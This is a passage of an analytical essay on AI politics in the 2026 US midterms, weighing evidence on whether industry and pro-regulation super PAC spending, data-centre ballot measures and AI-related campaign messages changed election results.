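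The companies were angry about the RAISE Act, which makes AI developers disclose safety incidents, much as California's SB 53 does. Bores had sponsored it in the state legislature, and Transformer's *We're all behind The Curve* described an industry campaign to kill it. A weaker version was already law by the time of the primary, but defeating Bores could still discourage other legislators from writing similar bills.

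*What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that industry super PACs aimed to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers behind them. The main group opposing Bores was Leading the Future, a network of super PACs. Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem* reports that the network's donors include Greg Brockman of OpenAI and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale.

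Barrientos reports in *AI Is Buying the 2026 Midterms* that outside groups spent more than $15 million on the primary, counting money both for and against Bores. OpenAI's and Anthropic's backers were funding rival groups, so Bores had wealthy supporters in the industry as well as opponents. He was also one of nine candidates, and a candidate in a field that size can easily lose without a super PAC opposing them.

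The result is therefore weak evidence that the spending caused his loss, and weaker evidence that Democratic voters disliked his bill. But the spending could frighten other candidates even if it had no effect on the vote. A House candidate might expect to raise a few million dollars, and would not want to test whether an opponent with far more money could change the result. Advertising also tends to matter more in primaries than in general elections, because primary voters cannot choose by party.

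Bores lost before the attack on Hugging Face. By September he thought the importance of AI to voters had "climbed dramatically", and he had started a group, Who Decides, to influence how Democrats respond to the technology. The group organises supporters but does not spend money on candidates, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the groups in AI politics. It therefore could not protect a candidate from the sort of advertising Bores had faced.

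### Obama's advice and the growth in talk about technology

Former President Barack Obama gave Democrats the opposite advice. At an event in early September with Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, he said they should campaign on AI and offer a plan for safety and for protecting children. He also wanted them to discuss its economic effects in "very concrete ways", including where jobs might disappear and what the government would do about it, according to a transcript quoted by Fortune.

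Obama was not running for office, so he had nothing to fear from a super PAC. The way he talked about AI was also safer than Bores's, because a candidate can talk about children and jobs without proposing a legal duty for OpenAI, and voters already understand both subjects.

Potential candidates for 2028 had nearly quadrupled their mentions of technology on X and nearly tripled them in press releases since the start of the year, according to a count by the research firm Upswing that Mills and Curi reported on 30 October. The count drew on nearly 30,000 posts from 38 X accounts and 3,868 press releases from the 16 contenders who held office, all published between 1 January and 15 October. Technology had become the second most common topic in the releases, after jobs and the economy.

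Reset Tech, the campaign group behind the count, had an interest in the result. The count also included phone bans in schools, which don't show where a governor stands on frontier models. If Upswing counted mentions rather than their share of all posts, part of the growth could reflect the fact that politicians usually publish more as an election approaches.

Still, a fourfold increase is too large to dismiss. It shows that the people with the most to gain from understanding Democratic voters thought technology was worth their time, though not that they were right.

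### The money on each side

AI-focused super PACs reported spending $72.3 million for or against candidates by 6 November, according to Gage, who used a tracker that Transformer built from federal filings. Groups that wanted more regulation spent $44.4 million of this, about 1.6 times the $27.9 million spent by groups opposed to heavy regulation, the side that candidates feared.

Larger figures also circulated, such as the $250 million in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), but that total includes spending by the cryptocurrency industry's super PACs. Gage's total leaves out advertising that super PACs and non-profits did not have to report as spending on a candidate.

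Much of the money supporting regulation also came from the AI industry. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, the non-profit at the centre of the largest pro-regulation network, and Amodei and some of Anthropic's researchers gave to its super PACs. Karpf's question about who should write the rules for AI applies to this money as much as to Amodei's essay. A candidate who accepted Public First's help was siding with one AI company against the backers of another.

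Tomorrow Together, a smaller group, has closer links to the Democratic Party. Rob Flaherty, who worked on Harris's 2024 campaign, founded it with Karthik Ganapathy. It spent $6.5 million supporting candidates who wanted more regulation, according to the AP article carried by ABC News. The article calls the group both "Tomorrow Together" and "Together Tomorrow", but Gage uses only the first name.

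The table summarises Gage's account of the four main groups.

| Group | Main backers | Aim | Results in the general election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen and Horowitz ($25 million each), Greg and Anna Brockman ($25 million) | One federal law that overrides state laws | Its candidates lost the Senate race in South Carolina and House races in Montana and North Carolina, but won in safe seats and one Florida district |
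| Public First | Anthropic, Amodei, Anthropic researchers | Binding rules for frontier AI companies | Four Democrats won, and one of five Republicans |
| Guardrails Alliance | AI workers, unions for teachers and professors | To make the industry's money a liability for candidates | All five of the candidates it opposed lost |
| Tomorrow Together | Led by Flaherty and Ganapathy | Limits on AI and data centres | All six of the candidates it opposed lost |

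Every candidate the last two groups opposed appears to have lost. Their combined total of 11 defeats counts Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice, because both groups opposed him. Nine of the ten candidates were Republicans, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and Gage herself warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that of the Democratic wave. White says similarly that the industry's super PACs went undefeated in races their candidates were always going to win.

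Judging by Public First's results, a candidate's position on AI may have mattered little. The group supported politicians in both parties who favoured safety rules, and Gage lists four Democrats and five Republicans among them. All four Democrats won, including Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047 and SB 53, who was elected to Congress from San Francisco. Of the five Republicans, only Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won. If voters had been choosing candidates for their views on AI safety, the Republicans should have done better.

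In Florida's 25th district, the industry network, Leading the Future, supported the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, and the safety network, Public First, supported his Republican opponent, Scott Singer. Moskowitz won. This was the only listed race in which the industry network supported the Democrat, but the result fits the view that party mattered more than AI.

Guardrails Alliance opposed one Democrat who lost, Representative Jimmy Gomez of Los Angeles. The national swing against Republicans can't explain his defeat, but local rivalries or a stronger opponent could.

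### Races where candidates argued about AI

Democrats flipped at least seven Republican Senate seats, according to the AP's count the morning after the election, cited in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). One of the seats was in Kansas, where the party had last won a Senate race in 1932. A swing that wide helps almost every Democrat, whatever they say about AI.

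The clearest debate over frontier AI was in Michigan, where Abdul El-Sayed, who wanted to halt research on the most advanced systems, defeated Mike Rogers, who had called for a slowdown. El-Sayed's victory shows that a candidate can propose a halt and still win a closely fought state. But voters were also choosing between a Democrat and a Republican, so the result does not establish that the proposal helped him or that voters preferred a halt to a slowdown.

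Alliance for a Better Future, a pro-industry group, spent about $1 million supporting Rogers even though he had broken with Trump on AI, presumably because it cared more about a Republican Senate than about his post on X. It also supported Susan Collins in Maine and Ashley Hinson in Iowa, and all three candidates lost.

In South Carolina, the campaign argument over AI was about data centres. Democrat Annie Andrews ran advertisements calling Republican Senator Darline Graham "Data Center Darline", and won in a state where Democrats rarely come close to winning. The AI industry's largest bet of the general election was on Graham, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Leading the Future's network spent $3.2 million supporting her according to federal records, or $4.8 million according to press accounts.

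The money may have done Graham more harm than good, because Andrews could use it against him. But Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that her advertisements presented him as a puppet of Trump who cared more about his data centres than about the cost of living. A voter could have been moved by Trump or by prices and ignored AI.

Democrats also took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans after taking a hard line on data centres in their campaigns, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). All three states have attracted a lot of data centre construction. Amy Acton, who won in Ohio, had proposed a conditional moratorium.

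Jon Ossoff's Senate race in Georgia is a poor test of his AI proposals for the same reason. Voters there were ending long Republican control of the governor's office, so we can't tell from his result how many people were persuaded by his proposals for inspectors or a treaty. Cait Conley's race in New York's 17th district is an even worse test. By late October New York was the only state that had passed a moratorium on data centres, so her promise to ban them only went further than the state's existing policy.

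### The 41 local measures

The local ballot measures are the best evidence that voters acted on their views about AI's infrastructure, because they involved no candidates or party labels. On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 measures related to data centres and took the restrictive side in 40. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. An early article, Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026), counted two exceptions, but later counts agree on one.

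The measures varied widely. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes a Semafor report that voters in Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban on data centres into the city's charter, while those in Perry, Ohio, put conditions on large operators that seek tax breaks. A Maine town adopted a 180-day moratorium. One Kansas measure banned a type of battery storage rather than data centres. Almost 20 of the 41 measures were in Ohio, so the national total depends heavily on one state.

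Places that hold such votes are also not typical, because opponents usually need a proposed project, or at least the fear of one, before they gather signatures or persuade a council to put a question on the ballot. The 40 results do not mean that 98% of American towns would vote the same way. But winning in places as politically different as California, Kansas and North Dakota would be hard without Republican votes.

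A survey of 1,000 adults in August gives some reason to doubt Bores's claim that people were channelling all their worries about AI into data centres. Researchers at the University of Massachusetts asked opponents of local data centres to explain their opposition in their own words, and described the answers in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). Among the respondents, 28% mentioned damage to the environment, such as the use of scarce water, and 15% mentioned noise or other harm to their quality of life. These are good reasons to oppose a data centre even if the AI it runs is safe.

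The survey came before the September warnings, and some people may not mention a fear that sounds far-fetched. Even so, a politician can't tell from the 40 results whether people support licensing frontier models.

### Whether AI won votes for Democrats

Many journalists thought AI had mattered in the elections. Chow (2026) wrote in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger about data centres helped Democrats win, and The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributed the Democratic victories at least partly to anxiety about AI and technology.

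Transformer was more doubtful, although an outlet that follows AI politics closely might be expected to overstate AI's influence. The day after the election, Hashim (2026) concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that "AI does not seem to have decided people's votes", except in certain local races and ballot measures. He still thought AI had played a role.

Newsweek listed opposition to data centres among the most discussed topics of the campaign, along with Trump, the cost of living and corruption. That is compatible with Hashim's view, because a subject can come up often in speeches and advertisements without changing who wins, especially if both candidates in a race say much the same thing about it.

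AI looks more important to voters in the exit polls than in an NBC poll from October. In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote, but in the October poll only 3% named AI data centres as the country's most important issue. Most of the difference comes from the questions. A voter can call any number of issues "major" but can name only one as the most important, and voters who dislike data centres may say they matter when asked about them directly.

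CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most voters who opposed a data centre in their community voted for Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed one but still predominantly voted for Republicans, so the issue evidently did not outweigh their party loyalty. Democrats who opposed one would mostly have voted Democratic anyway. AI could have changed the result only through voters in between, such as independents and wavering Republicans, and the totals do not show how many of them it swayed.

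NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reported that Democrats had a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among battleground voters. The poll was for Climate Power, an advocacy group with an interest in that conclusion. The figure would also be more informative alongside the party's advantage on other issues. If voters also preferred Democrats by about 20 points on health care and prices, they were probably just tired of Republicans.

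Other evidence suggests that they were. PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) described most voters in the AP's national survey as exhausted and exasperated by Trump. CBS News (2026) found that the economic issues that had helped Trump win in 2024 hurt his party two years later. Either would be enough for a large Democratic victory in a midterm, when the president's party usually loses seats even in good times.

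Newsweek tried to isolate the effect of AI by rating every member of Congress from 1 (sceptic) to 5 (booster). Of the first 15 House Republicans to lose, 13 (87%) were boosters. Newsweek took this as a sign that supporting AI had hurt candidates, but that can't be judged without knowing how many of the Republicans who kept their seats were also boosters. If about 87% of Republicans in competitive districts were boosters, a swing against the party that had nothing to do with AI would produce the same result. Republicans generally favoured data centres in Newsweek's ratings, averaging 3.64, compared with 1.97 for Democrats.

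Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races, roughly a quarter of the total, ran advertisements against data centres or the technology industry, according to a count cited by Merchant. But *Reason* noted that Democrats who emphasised data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not. Campaign operatives in both parties had told the *New York Post* before the election that the message was performing badly.

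Reason, which defends data centres, nevertheless argued that the issue had mattered. It suggested that a Democrat could no longer stand out by opposing data centres once Republican candidates had turned against them too. Another possible explanation is that Democrats in difficult districts were more likely to campaign against data centres because they needed Republican votes. They would then have done worse than other Democrats even if the advertisements had helped.

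Reason also pointed out that voters' main worry about data centres was higher electricity prices, so AI and the economy are not fully separate explanations. Someone who votes against a Republican because of an electricity bill may tell one pollster that the issue was the cost of living and another that it was data centres.

Hashim's judgement is therefore the best supported. The issue of data centres decided local measures and may have helped candidates in some close races, most plausibly in South Carolina. There is almost no evidence that fear of losing control of frontier models, the subject of the September argument, changed votes in either direction.

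The results may still change how politicians behave. Hashim expected members of Congress to be less afraid of the industry's super PACs after Leading the Future's defeats. That effect hardly depends on whether the money caused those defeats, just as the effect of Bores's loss hardly depended on whether money had caused it. But the network finished with more than $20 million unspent and promised to return in 2028, so candidates emboldened by the November results could face it in a primary, where it is likely to be more effective.

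### How to separate AI from the economy and Trump

Comparing similar towns would be a good way to start estimating AI's effect on the vote. Suppose, using invented figures, that the Democratic share rose by 9 points in Ohio towns where a company had proposed a data centre, and by 7 points in otherwise similar towns where no company had. Trump's unpopularity and high prices affected both groups, so they would account for about 7 points, leaving about 2 for the proposed data centre. Those 2 points would change the margin in a two-party race by 4 points, which is enough to decide a close contest but could not explain a victory as large as the one in November.

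The method works only if votes in the two groups of towns would otherwise have shifted together. Companies look for cheap land and good power lines, so the towns they choose already differ from the others. Researchers could test this assumption by checking whether votes in the two groups shifted together in earlier elections. Researchers would also miss any effect that was the same everywhere, such as that of a national advertisement or the news about Hugging Face.

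To detect a national effect, pollsters would need to have interviewed the same people in August and again after the election. They could then compare voters who had the same opinions of Trump and the economy in August, and see whether those more worried about AI became more likely to vote Democratic. Asking people afterwards to explain their vote is much less reliable, because many repeat reasons they heard from their party.

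Researchers could learn more from experiments in which a campaign shows an advertisement about AI to a randomly chosen half of a list of voters, shows the other half one about prices, and interviews both groups later. Trump's standing would be about the same in each group, so it would be unlikely to explain a difference in their answers. Researchers could also vary the AI message to learn whether calling for outside inspectors wins as many votes as opposing data centres. The week after the election, Tomorrow Together announced a research project on how to talk to voters about AI, with $1.1 million to start. The money could pay for such tests, though a political group has little reason to publish the messages that fail.

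The 2028 Democratic presidential primaries will be a clearer test of whether AI matters to voters than the midterms were. The candidates will all belong to the same party and oppose Trump, so voters who care about AI will have to choose between the candidates' proposals on it.
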